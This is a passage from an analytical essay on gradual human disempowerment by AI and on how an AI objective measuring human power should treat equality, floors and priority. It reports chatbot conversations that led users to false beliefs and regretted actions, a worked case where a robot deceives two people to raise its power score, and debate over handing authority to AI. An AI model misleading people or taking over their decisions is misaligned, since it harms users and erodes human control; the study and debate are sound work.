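Critics have questioned several parts of the argument for gradual disempowerment. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* doubts the premise that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, the danger may be closer than Kulveit and colleagues think, and their proposed remedies may work less well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. That assumption could fail if the loss of influence caused enough disruption to slow AI development. A reader commenting on the forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios, which seems fair, since the paper mostly describes pressures and says little about how strong they are.

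*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue against two reasons for hoping that people might not need leverage. The first is that AI could make the economy so large that a tiny fraction of it would be plenty for everyone, but an AI with insatiable goals would still want that fraction. The second is that the law could go on protecting people after they had stopped being useful, but whether laws last depends on how large a loss they can impose on the AI relative to its output. If a law still binds after people have lost all leverage, either another AI enforces it or the AI has a built-in constraint, so people's safety depends on how well aligned an AI is. The paper compares people to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. In its model, however, imperfect alignment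 could be enough if human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, and people would keep leverage if they controlled something the AI depends on.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the direction of civilisation, but adds that depending on AI doesn't have to lead to this. Having little influence at some point counts as permanent disempowerment only if there is no realistic way to get it back. P at a single moment doesn't capture this difference, because two societies can have the same P today even if only one of them could still take back control from its AI systems.

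### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the problem with indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. The first large measurement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), instead examined individual people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

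They used Claude models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would leave moral judgments to the AI, or would hand over personal decisions to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Severe risks were rare. The most common was the risk of false beliefs, which was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. The rates varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

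Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example that someone was conspiring against them, and some had ended relationships because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values. Many of these users had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

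In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others, so their ratings are a poor way to detect these risks.

False beliefs should lower P, because people who misunderstand their situation choose worse ways of getting what they want. But P would fall only if the AI system's model of human behaviour includes those beliefs. Handing over decisions need not lower P. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult message could still write it alone, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. Even if the person lost the ability to write such messages,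 the formula would count the chatbot's help as part of their power.

A change in what people want would not affect P, because the formula gives every possible goal the same weight, whichever one the person actually has. If an AI system talked everybody into wanting the same thing, each goal would be as attainable as before. Weighting goals equally avoids having to guess what people want, but it leaves out the power to change what they want, which is one of the most effective kinds of power an AI system could have over people.

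Misleading people can even raise the score. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people each have one goal and must choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability ¾. If only one does, that person's chance is ⅓ and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a chance of ⅙. Each does best by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose, so with correct expectations, one cooperates and the other refuses. But if the robot convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate. With ξ = 1, this raises P by about 1.5 bits, but it works only as long as the robot controls what each believes about the other.

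## Whether equal weakness is objectionable

Most people who care a lot about equality would agree that an AI system had done something bad if it left everyone with a choice of two rooms. They and their critics disagree about whether the equality would be good in any respect. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for well-being. Power is different in some ways, because one person's power can consist of control over another.

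### Making the sighted blind

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. This belief doesn't explain what is wrong with equal disempowerment because, like the Gini index, it doesn't rank any equal state above another. To object to it, an egalitarian must also care how well off people are.

The levelling-down objection is about the move from inequality to equality. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in one way, however it happens. Suppose half of a population is blind. Blinding the other half would remove the inequality without helping anybody, yet telic egalitarians seem to have to accept that the result is in one way better. Parfit also imagines a natural disaster that destroys the extra resources of the better-off and benefits no one. Egalitarians can't explain our reaction to that case by pointing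 to a wrongful act, because nobody has committed one. A similar case in the building would be a power cut that leaves Ada, Ben and Cleo with two rooms each. A telic egalitarian would have to count this as good in one way, although even Cleo has lost rooms.

Critics who raise the levelling-down objection have to claim that levelling down is not good in any respect, because egalitarians can agree that it is wrong and that it makes things worse overall.

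### Better in one respect, worse overall

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about both equality and how well off people are. Their view resembles a score that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the mean. Sen's measure, for example, is the mean minus the absolute Gini. On this measure, the cut in power lowers the penalty from 1.33 to 0 but also lowers the mean from 4.67 to 1, so the score falls from 3.33 to 1. A pluralist can accept that levelling down improves one part of the score and still firmly oppose it.

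Parfit (2012) replies that this doesn't answer the objection. A moral theory can be right about which outcomes are better overall and still be implausible about what makes them better. If it is absurd to see anything good in blinding people, a theory that implies there is something good in it is mistaken, even if its overall judgments are always right. Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, notes that some egalitarians consider "better in one respect" too modest a claim to embarrass them.

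For a designer, a pluralist score also brings a more practical problem. Parfit asks how a state with everyone at 150 units of well-being compares with one where half the people have N units and half have 200. For N between about 120 and 150, Parfit thinks pluralists may find this hard to answer, and that they have no principled way to do so. A formula has to give an answer. If the score is the mean minus λ times the absolute Gini, the two states are equally good when

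N = 200 × (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

This gives 120 for λ = 0.5, 133 for λ = 1 and 150 for λ = 2. Preferring everyone at 150 to half at 140 and half at 200 therefore requires a λ above 1.33. That preference seems fairly moderate, but with the same λ in a large population, the objective also increases when the person ahead of everyone else is weakened.

### Temkin and the Slogan

Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection gets much of its force from a rarely stated premise. This premise, which Temkin calls the Slogan, is that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. Blinding the sighted is better for nobody, so if the Slogan is true, it isn't better in any respect, and equality has no value of its own.

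Temkin then looks for counterexamples to the Slogan by comparing two possible afterlives. In the first, saints do better than sinners, as they deserve. In the second, the sinners do better than the saints, though nobody is worse off than in the first. The Slogan implies that the second afterlife is in no way worse. Most people would disagree, because they think it is bad for mass murderers to end up happier than saints, even if no one is harmed.

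A further case involves future generations. People could use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have different children a few years later. If they use up the resources, their children would not otherwise have been better off, because those children would never have existed. The parents benefit. Using up the resources is therefore worse for no one, although most people think it is the worse policy.

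These cases are good evidence that the Slogan is too broad, but they don't show that equality is one of the exceptions. Someone can believe that murderers shouldn't flourish and still see nothing good in blinding people. Their reaction to blinding may not depend on a general premise. The philosopher Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan by arguing that freedom, autonomy and rights can all be good for particular people, so accepting the Slogan doesn't mean giving them up. He argues that equality of outcome can't be good for people in this way. Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect.

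The Slogan also makes equal weakness look harmless on some views of what is good for people. Temkin points out that if only conscious experience has value, freedom and autonomy matter only through their effects on experience. An AI system could then leave everyone powerless but content without making anyone worse off. To object, we would have to hold that power is good for people apart from its effects on their experience, or that it has value even if it is good for no one.

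A designer can rule out levelling down without settling whether equality has value in itself, because a strictly increasing score ranks states only by how good they are overall. Temkin could accept such a score and still think that equality has some value.

### Giving priority to the weak

Parfit describes an alternative, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, P, resembles this view most closely. In the power cut, each person's term in the formula gets worse, and the formula has no separate term for equality that could improve.

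A strong enough priority for the worse-off can also rank an outcome where everyone is at 150 above one where half are at 140 and half at 200, and it never rewards levelling down.

| View | Formula it resembles | Is the levelled state better than the unequal one in any respect? |
|---|---|---|
| Only equality matters | Minus the Gini index | Yes, and better overall |
| Equality and the level both matter | Mean minus λ times the absolute Gini | Yes, but worse overall unless λ is large |
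| Benefits to the weak matter more | P | No |
| The weakest come first | Weakest person's power, with ties broken by the next weakest | No |

Temkin thinks the priority view is plausible but denies that it is a form of egalitarianism, because it isn't concerned with how people fare relative to one another. If the AI system can open a thousand more rooms to Ada without making Ben or Cleo worse off, P goes up, although a telic egalitarian would consider the wider gap bad in one respect. Temkin also reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that the priority view is impersonal, and so conflicts with the spirit of the Slogan too. If that is right, people who reject equality because of the Slogan can't simply switch to the priority view.

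However, the formula doesn't prove that its designer holds the priority view, because P can also be written as mean power minus Kolm's inequality index, and levelling down can lower that index.

Parfit assumes that each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it, because otherwise we can't tell whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Options clearly aren't equal benefits, since a fifth room is worth more to Cleo than a 257th is to Ada. Bits are better, but the bit gained in going from 2 options to 4 may still do more for a person than the bit gained in going from a million to two million. Some of the extra weight that P gives to the weak may therefore reflect how useful the options are to them rather than moral priority.

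People can also value equality without thinking that inequality makes an outcome worse. Parfit calls such people deontic egalitarians. They might hold that the weak have a claim to be raised to the level of the strong, but no claim to have the strong brought down. This view is more like a rule about which actions are permissible than a score for outcomes, and it avoids the levelling down objection completely. But it may give no reason to correct an inequality that nobody caused. If the wind blew Cleo's door shut, some deontic egalitarians would see no injustice in it.

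### When weakening the strong helps the weak

These arguments assume that the strong can lose something without anyone else gaining, which is often false of power. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), discuss goods whose value to a person depends on how much of them other people have. If three people bid for one flat, taking money from the richer two improves the poorest bidder's chance of getting it. This looks like levelling down if we count money, but not if we count the chance of getting the flat.

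Suppose Ada has power over Cleo because she holds a master key to Cleo's four rooms, and half the time when Cleo wants one of them, Ada has already taken it. Cleo's capability for each room is then ½, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1 effective option. If the AI system takes the key away, Ada drops from 256 to 252 and Cleo rises from 1 to 4. With Ben still at 16, P rises from −0.09 to 1.66. Ada has lost power, but this isn't levelling down, because Cleo has gained.

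Power to act on the world is different. Ada's other 252 rooms don't limit what Cleo can do, and closing them gives Cleo nothing. The same is true of the ability to read or to cure one's own illness. Many kinds of power are mixed. A law degree, for example, helps its owner both defeat opponents in court and draft contracts that benefit both sides. Before a designer accepts a loss for the strong, the AI system's model should show which weaker person gains from it, and how.

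Egalitarians sometimes use a similar point against Parfit, arguing that people who become richer may take control of the government. A commentary on Mises Wire, published by a libertarian institute, replies that Parfit's objection is to the idea that equality has value for its own sake, which the bad effects of inequality don't support. The reply is correct about well-being, but when we are distributing power itself, one person's control over another is part of the distribution and not a side effect.

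However, the formula doesn't capture every kind of control. Suppose Ada's key can only lock Cleo in, and Ada would never use it, whatever she wanted. Removing the key doesn't change what either of them can attain, so P stays the same. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, holds that a person is dominated if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. On this view, removing the key makes Cleo freer, but P gives the AI system no reason to remove it.

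### One person, one vote

Almost everyone may accept levelling down when it comes to votes. Peña-Rangel (2022), in *Political equality, plural voting, and the leveling down objection*, asks us to imagine that giving better-educated people extra votes leads to better decisions, which leave everyone better off, including those with fewer votes. Most people would still object, even though insisting on one person, one vote would then make everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Peña-Rangel concludes that we can't hold both that levelling down is never right and that everyone should have one vote.

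The case does involve levelling down in well-being. It doesn't involve levelling down in power, because votes are positional. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and each expects the others to vote at random. If Ada has three votes, Ada always wins, while Ben and Cleo each get their way half the time. With one vote each, all three get their way three quarters of the time. If the two results are the only goals, the formula gives these effective options:

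| Procedure | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes for Ada, one each for the others | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One vote each | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| A coin toss, with no votes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking two votes from Ada more than doubles the effective options of the other two voters. The equivalent of levelling down would instead be to replace the original vote with the coin toss, which takes power from Ada and gives none to anyone else. Few supporters of one person, one vote would want that.

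This reply is weaker for a large electorate. Suppose 100,000 of a million voters have a second vote. If everyone votes at random, abolishing the second votes raises an ordinary voter's chance of deciding the result from about 0.07% to 0.08%. It is hard to believe that such a small gain could justify, say, a 10% loss of income for everyone. If "one person, one vote" is still right, the reason must be something other than each voter's influence on the result.

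The objection to plural voting may be about status. A law that gives extra votes to the educated publicly ranks citizens. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, imagines a society whose voting machines secretly count half the citizens' votes twice. Nobody knows, and the double counting doesn't change any outcomes. Cox thinks these citizens still relate to one another as equals, and that unequal power is bad mainly because people can use it to make others defer to them. This suggests that people object to plural voting because it treats some citizens as inferior.

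If so, equal votes benefit the people who would otherwise rank lower, and the loss of well-being isn't purely for the sake of equality. Peña-Rangel calls a position of this kind the compatibility view and rejects it. The view requires that one person, one vote be strictly necessary for some important interest other than an interest in equality, which seems hard to establish. For example, a lottery for the extra votes would avoid insulting anyone, but many people would probably still prefer equal votes.

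The argument therefore succeeds against a rule that nobody may ever sacrifice well-being for equality, but it doesn't support weakening everybody to make their power equal. If anything, it makes rule by a benevolent AI system harder to defend, because if people are allowed to turn down better decisions to have an equal vote, they are presumably also allowed to turn them down to have a vote at all.

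### Equal citizens, all powerless

The coin toss treats all three people equally and leaves none of them any say. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two dimensions of political power. The horizontal dimension compares private citizens with one another, and the vertical compares citizens with officials. Under a dictatorship, citizens can be perfectly equal on the horizontal dimension because none of them has any power. Their complaint is that officials have more power than they do, or that they have too little power in absolute terms, which the political theorist Adrian Blau discusses as political sufficiency.

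In the levelled building, Ada, Ben and Cleo are equal horizontally, and the AI system that controls the doors is the official. If a mayor and a judge also have to ask the AI system for access, they may be as weak as everyone else. Power would then look equal both horizontally and vertically in a comparison that leaves out the AI system.

Dworkin also distinguished impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they make by their own vote or decision, while influence includes the difference they make by persuading others. Josse argues in *Dworkin and Political Equality* that political equality requires equal impact but not equal influence, and that equal impact is desirable on both dimensions. This standard would be too weak for a society with persuasive AI systems, because an AI system without a vote has no impact but could still decide an election by changing what most voters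 believe.

### Rule by automation

Some philosophers see equal subjection to machines as an advantage. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated decisions can promote freedom and equality. They discuss only how governments apply and enforce the law, for example with cameras that issue traffic tickets or algorithms that decide on bail.

The argument about freedom starts from Pettit's account of domination. Only an agent can dominate people, and it does so by having arbitrary power to interfere with them on purpose. Laws reduce domination because they limit what officials can do, but somebody still has to apply them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has wide discretion, so the people the officer stops depend on the officer's will. They may have to flatter the officer or worry about the officer's mood. An automated system has no will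 of its own, so replacing the officer with one removes a possible dominator.

On equality, Sparks and Jayaram draw on Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who argues that democracy matters because it prevents some people from being socially above others. Kolodny distinguishes positive procedures, such as votes, in which everyone has some influence, from merely equal ones, such as lotteries, in which nobody has any. Merely equal procedures have the advantage that no group can capture them. Kolodny also sees something good in inherited laws, because the dead can't be our social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think machines can't be our social superiors either.

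This argument works well for a traffic camera, but it is less convincing for an AI system that plans ahead and chooses how much power everyone should have. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will because they considered it remote from their concerns in 2022. A system that pursues P across many situations is much closer to that description than a camera is.

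Kolodny's own example also makes it harder to argue that people who are equally weak under an AI system have no superior. As Cox describes it, a class of ascetic warriors governs a society with perfect justice and takes no benefit for itself. Kolodny thinks the warriors are still a superior class, because they have greater power and authority over others and no firm disposition to refrain from using it. He considers such inequality especially serious in politics, where people can't opt out of decisions that are final and backed by force. If an AI system with aims of its own replaced the warriors, it is unclear why the hierarchy would disappear. It would disappear if only persons can be superiors, but then the argument depends much more on what kind of thing the AI system is than on how it governs.

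Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, shows why relational egalitarians, who care about people relating to one another as equals, could disagree about whether equal weakness is objectionable. Some start from an objection to caste. A society without castes gives everyone the same status, but it doesn't require equal power if any inequality has an acceptable justification. Citizens equally subject to an AI system would form no castes among themselves. Others start from friendship, where deciding things together as equals is part of what makes the relationship valuable. If a third party always chooses two friends' holidays, the friends have equal power over that choice but don't make it together. On this view, equal subjection removes something valuable, though Viehoff doubts that the ideals of friendship apply to a whole political community.

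Some republicans deny that domination needs an agent. Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park who could overpower men and women alike. If the society is sexist and punishes only attacks on men, she argues, only the women are dominated. Vincent Chiao similarly argues that slavery is objectionable because the law makes the slave a social inferior. On these views, an automated system can take part in domination even without a will. But both examples depend on some people having a lower standing than others, so they don't clearly show that a system is objectionable if it puts everyone in the same low position.

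Sparks and Jayaram themselves feel uneasy about a machine sending people to prison. They suggest that citizens and officials normally judge each other. A judge can sentence a person, but that person can blame or resent the judge, who is at least somewhat vulnerable to this. People can criticise an automated system, but it makes little sense to resent it. They aren't sure how much this matters, and the point seems more relevant to who should run a courtroom than to how many choices people have.

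### People who steer the system

An obvious objection to Sparks and Jayaram is that automated systems carry out the wishes of whoever designs or owns them. Sparks and Jayaram accept this in some cases. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and customers have no control over the bank and no way to contest its decisions, the algorithm just carries out the bankers' wishes. For automation to reduce domination, the people's representatives would have to set up the system, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it would have to rely on reasons that everyone can accept.

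Under these demanding conditions, citizens choose the rules and can challenge the results, so they share control of the system rather than being equally powerless. *Rule by Automation* therefore defends machines that apply rules people control. It offers little support for an AI system that decides by itself what people may do, even if it treats them all alike.

Owners can also undo equality among humans. Suppose each person in the building can normally reach two rooms, but Ada has a password that makes the AI system open any of 256. Ada then has 8 bits and the others have 1. The formula measures what Ada could attain, not what Ada usually does, so it would reflect this advantage, but only if the system's model includes the password. If it doesn't, the calculated figures will be equally low for all three people, even though Ada can rule the other two at will.

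Even without a password, people who train or update the system can later change whom it favours. This gives them greater power over others, and under Kolodny's condition, equality would require them at least to be firmly disposed not to use it, as something they owe to the others.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026) covered the dispute in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions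 over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei responded the same day, denying the belief that people should "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion absurd (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine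 human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Not everyone found the denial convincing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address the earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

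Executives at rival companies spoke up for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei. All of these people run competing businesses, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

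The idea of a handover isn't limited to one company. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently, and who prefers this only to human extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said in a lecture that people share this expectation because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

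According to Mills, supporters of handing over decisions argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that refusing to let a better decision-maker take over can even be unethical. This argument is about results. It leaves out that people can reasonably want a say in decisions that others would make better, as Peña-Rangel's voting case shows. The comparison with driving works best where people keep the choice that matters to them, as passengers in a self-driving car do when they choose the destination.

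Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks has a similar basis, but much of governing consists of tasks. Deciding who gets a hospital bed or a building permit is a task, and an AI system might do it more fairly than any official. An AI system that distributed a whole economy's resources, as in the 2024 essay, would be much closer to governing than to driving a car, even if it gave everybody an equal share.

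## Floors and absolute terms

People who value equal power can reject the levelled state, with its 2 rooms each, if they also specify how much power is enough. Adrian Blau recommends this to defenders of political equality. He is partly answering a thought experiment by the philosopher David Estlund, in which the two sides of a debate get either 50 and 60 minutes or 2 minutes each. Someone who cares only about equality has to prefer the 2 minutes. Blau replies that 2 minutes is too short to discuss anything, and that most theorists would happily choose 40 minutes each over 50 and 60. He calls levelling down strong when it leaves people equal below a sufficient level, and weak when it leaves them equal at or above that level. Egalitarians who set a threshold can reject strong levelling down while still accepting the weak kind.

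Giving each speaker 40 minutes is appealing partly because debating time is positional, so a speaker gains when the opponent has less. Closing 240 of Ada's 256 rooms benefits nobody, but if 4 rooms are enough, the 16 she keeps are still more than enough, and the closure is only weak levelling down. A threshold therefore permits some losses that benefit nobody, while a strictly increasing score would count them against the AI system.

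The threshold also has to be absolute. Blau distinguishes the claim that everyone should have at least a fixed amount from the claim that everyone should have at least some share of what others have, such as half the average. In the unequal state, Ada, Ben and Cleo have 8, 4 and 2 bits, so half the average is 2.33 bits and Cleo falls short. The AI system could meet this relative threshold by cutting Ada to 6 bits. The average would drop to 4 bits, and Cleo would have exactly half of it without gaining any rooms.

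The effect of a floor also depends on what it measures. Blau considers a proposal to give graduates three votes and everyone else two, so that everyone has more votes than under one person, one vote. If Ada has three votes and Ben and Cleo have two each, any two of them can still outvote the third, so each has the same influence as with one vote each. But if Ada has five votes, she decides everything, as in the earlier voting example, even though Ben and Cleo have two votes each. A floor of one vote per person would allow this, while a floor on individual power could prevent it.

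### Which states each design excludes

Designers can add a concern for the level of power in several ways. The table shows whether an AI system could move from the unequal state to either of the other two.

| Design | Levelled state (2 rooms each) | Middle state (10 rooms each) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has at least 1 bit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Everyone has at least 2 bits | Excluded | Allowed |
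| Everyone has at least 3 bits | Excluded | Allowed, though the unequal state is not |
| Nobody has less than now | Excluded | Excluded |
| Maximise the weakest person's power | Excluded | Preferred |
| Maximise average bits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Keep aggregate power P at 1.66 or more, with ξ = 1 | Excluded | Allowed |

Most of these designs exclude the levelled state, so this test alone is a poor way to choose between them.

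A floor only separates allowed states from forbidden ones, and the rest of the objective determines which allowed state the AI system chooses. Suppose the floor is 2 bits per person and the system otherwise minimises the Gini index. It could leave everyone exactly at the floor, with 4 rooms each, because all equal states have the same Gini index. Total power would fall from 14 bits to 6. The floor limits this equal disempowerment but doesn't prevent it.

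### A floor that some people cannot reach

A high floor can make the people above it worse off. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that this happens whenever bringing people up to a minimum takes absolute priority over small benefits to those who already have enough. Illness and accidents will always leave some people below the minimum, and spending more will always help a few of them.

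Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour inconveniences drivers trivially and slightly reduces the number of people who suffer serious injuries, so the rule requires it. The same reasoning requires each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or slower traffic harms the economy so much that it pushes more people below the minimum than it saves. Applied to everything else people do, the rule uses up all resources above the minimum, so the minimum becomes a maximum. Widerquist gives no data for the factual assumptions, but they seem reasonable. An AI system that could always do a little more for the people who are hardest to help would have the same reason to keep taking options from everyone else.

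Paula Casal and Yitzhak Benbaji have considered sufficiency views with several thresholds. People below a low threshold might get strong priority, and further gains might stop mattering only at a much higher one. Widerquist replies that the higher threshold then becomes the maximum, and the best-off people all end up exactly at it. This may be acceptable to a designer if the higher threshold is very high.

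Another response is to get as many people as possible to the floor, but this can be very bad for those far below it. Suppose the floor is 8 rooms, Ben has 7 and Cleo has 2. If the AI system takes a room from Cleo and gives it to Ben, one more person reaches the floor. But this moves a room from a worse-off person to a better-off one, the opposite of the transfers favoured under the Pigou–Dalton principle. The objective also doesn't protect people who can't reach the floor, because the count stays the same even if Cleo loses everything.

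Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, points out that most current defenders of sufficiency avoid this problem. They want everyone to have enough or to be as close to it as possible, and some give more weight to people further below the threshold. But they usually still give absolute priority to people below the threshold. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* develops a formal version of sufficientarianism with this priority as its basic axiom.

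Knight thinks this priority is excessive. With a threshold of 100 units, it ranks two people with 100 each above one with 200 and one with 99. It would still rank everyone having 100 above billions of people having 200 and only one having 99. In terms of power, suppose the floor is 3 bits, eight billion people have 20 bits each, and one person has 2.99. If the only way to get that person to 3 bits were to bring everyone else down to 3, the AI system would do it, so the floor itself would cause equal disempowerment.

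The philosopher Roger Crisp defends absolute priority but limits it to benefits that aren't trivial. Knight objects that a benefit just below this limit would then have almost no weight, while an infinitesimally larger one would outweigh any gain to people above the threshold.

### Giving the shortfall a limited weight

Knight suggests treating sufficiency as one value to balance against others. A simple formula that does this is

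score = average power − k × average shortfall,

where a person's shortfall is the number of bits they are below the floor. Each bit below the floor counts 1 + k times as much as a bit above it. This fits the view of Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that our reasons for benefiting them further are of a different kind.

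With a floor of 3 bits, Cleo is 1 bit short in the unequal state, so the score is 4.67 − k/3. The middle state scores 3.32, which is higher once k exceeds about 4. The levelled state scores 1 − 2k, which is lower than both at every positive k. Losing power always lowers the score, so levelling down never raises it. The designer still has to choose both the floor and k, which Knight counts as an extra burden compared with views that simply give priority to the worse off.

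As with P at a fixed ξ, small gains to many people can then outweigh one person's loss. With k = 4, confining someone who had 3 bits to a single room lowers the total by 15 bits. The AI system could offset this by giving 15,000 people above the floor a thousandth of a bit each.

Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the case. Knight imagines an airport replacing a shabby terminal, which would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings but probably cause a few serious injuries during construction. Most of us would probably let the airport build it. But we would also stop the broadcast of a World Cup final to save one person trapped in the transmitter room from painful electric shocks, however many people were watching. Knight thinks the second case misleads us, partly because we can identify the victim. But an AI system that locks up a particular person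 for everyone else's convenience seems closer to the transmitter room, and many people would want a firmer guarantee there than any finite k provides.

### No one below their present level

A designer could avoid choosing a number by requiring that nobody end up with less power than they have now. At the start, this rule can be met if leaving things alone preserves everyone's power. It also rules out all levelling down.

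However, the rule entrenches whatever distribution exists when it takes effect. The AI system may not close even one of Ada's 256 rooms to open ten for Cleo. In the earlier example, the rule would forbid taking away Ada's master key to Cleo's rooms. It would protect a dictator's power as much as a prisoner's. If the building were already in the levelled state, the rule would give the AI system no reason to improve it.

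A less conservative version protects each person's present level only up to a cap. With a cap of 3 bits, Ada and Ben are each guaranteed 3 bits and Cleo is guaranteed 2. This allows the middle state and excludes the levelled one, and nobody can use it to defend a very large share of power. It doesn't help Cleo, and it lets the AI system cut Ada to 8 rooms even if nobody benefits, so the rest of the objective has to address both problems.

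The rule could instead compare the power people have with the power they would have had under some other policy. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for bystanders, using a reference assistant as the baseline. Because they compared totals over a whole episode, a bystander who was helpless for a while but made up for it later would not count as disempowered.

Whether a rule against losses allows an assistant can also depend on the reference. In one of their layouts, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment left the user with much less empowerment than an assistant that served only the user, but it left both people with more than an assistant that acted at random. The rule would therefore allow the first assistant if the reference were random behaviour, and forbid it if the reference were the assistant that served only the user.

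In the building, the natural baseline may be having no AI system at all. If the owner would then have locked all but two rooms, the levelled state leaves nobody worse off than the baseline, and the rule allows it. This baseline also gets weaker over time if people come to rely on the AI system, because the less they could do without it, the less it would have to guarantee them.

### The weakest person first

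Maximin, the rule of maximising only the weakest person's power, excludes the levelled state because Cleo would fall from 2 bits to 1. It prefers the middle state because Cleo would rise to 3.32 bits. Maximin doesn't need a threshold, so nobody has to decide how much power is enough.

Maximin also doesn't guarantee any particular amount of power. If one person in the population is in a permanent coma and has 0 bits, the lowest value is 0 whatever the AI system does. Maximin then can't distinguish between the unequal, middle and levelled states for everybody else, whereas leximin can because it breaks ties.

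But leximin gives the weakest person absolute priority at every level of power, so it has Widerquist's problem with no threshold above which the problem ends. An AI system following leximin would leave everybody with 4.01 effective options if that were the only way to raise Cleo from 4 to 4.01. Crisp, whom Knight quotes, suggests that such priority is "almost as absurd as leveling down".

### Rewarding the average

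An absolute term rewards a high level of human power directly. The simplest one is average power in bits. It excludes both the levelled state and the middle state, since the average falls from 4.67 bits to 1 and 3.32 respectively. On its own, it doesn't protect any individual, because the average would also be 4.67 if Ada had 14 bits and the other two had none.

Absolute terms work better together. Maximin alone doesn't discourage the AI system from cutting Ada and Ben to 4 rooms each, but adding a small reward for the average number of bits fixes this. If the score is the weakest person's bits plus a tenth of the average, the unequal state scores 2.47 and the state with 4 rooms each scores 2.2. The reward must be large enough to outweigh whatever else the system gains from locking rooms.

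A penalty for inequality needs a stronger counterweight, as the thresholds for λ and Jiang and Lu's fair-efficient rewards showed.

### A limit on aggregate power

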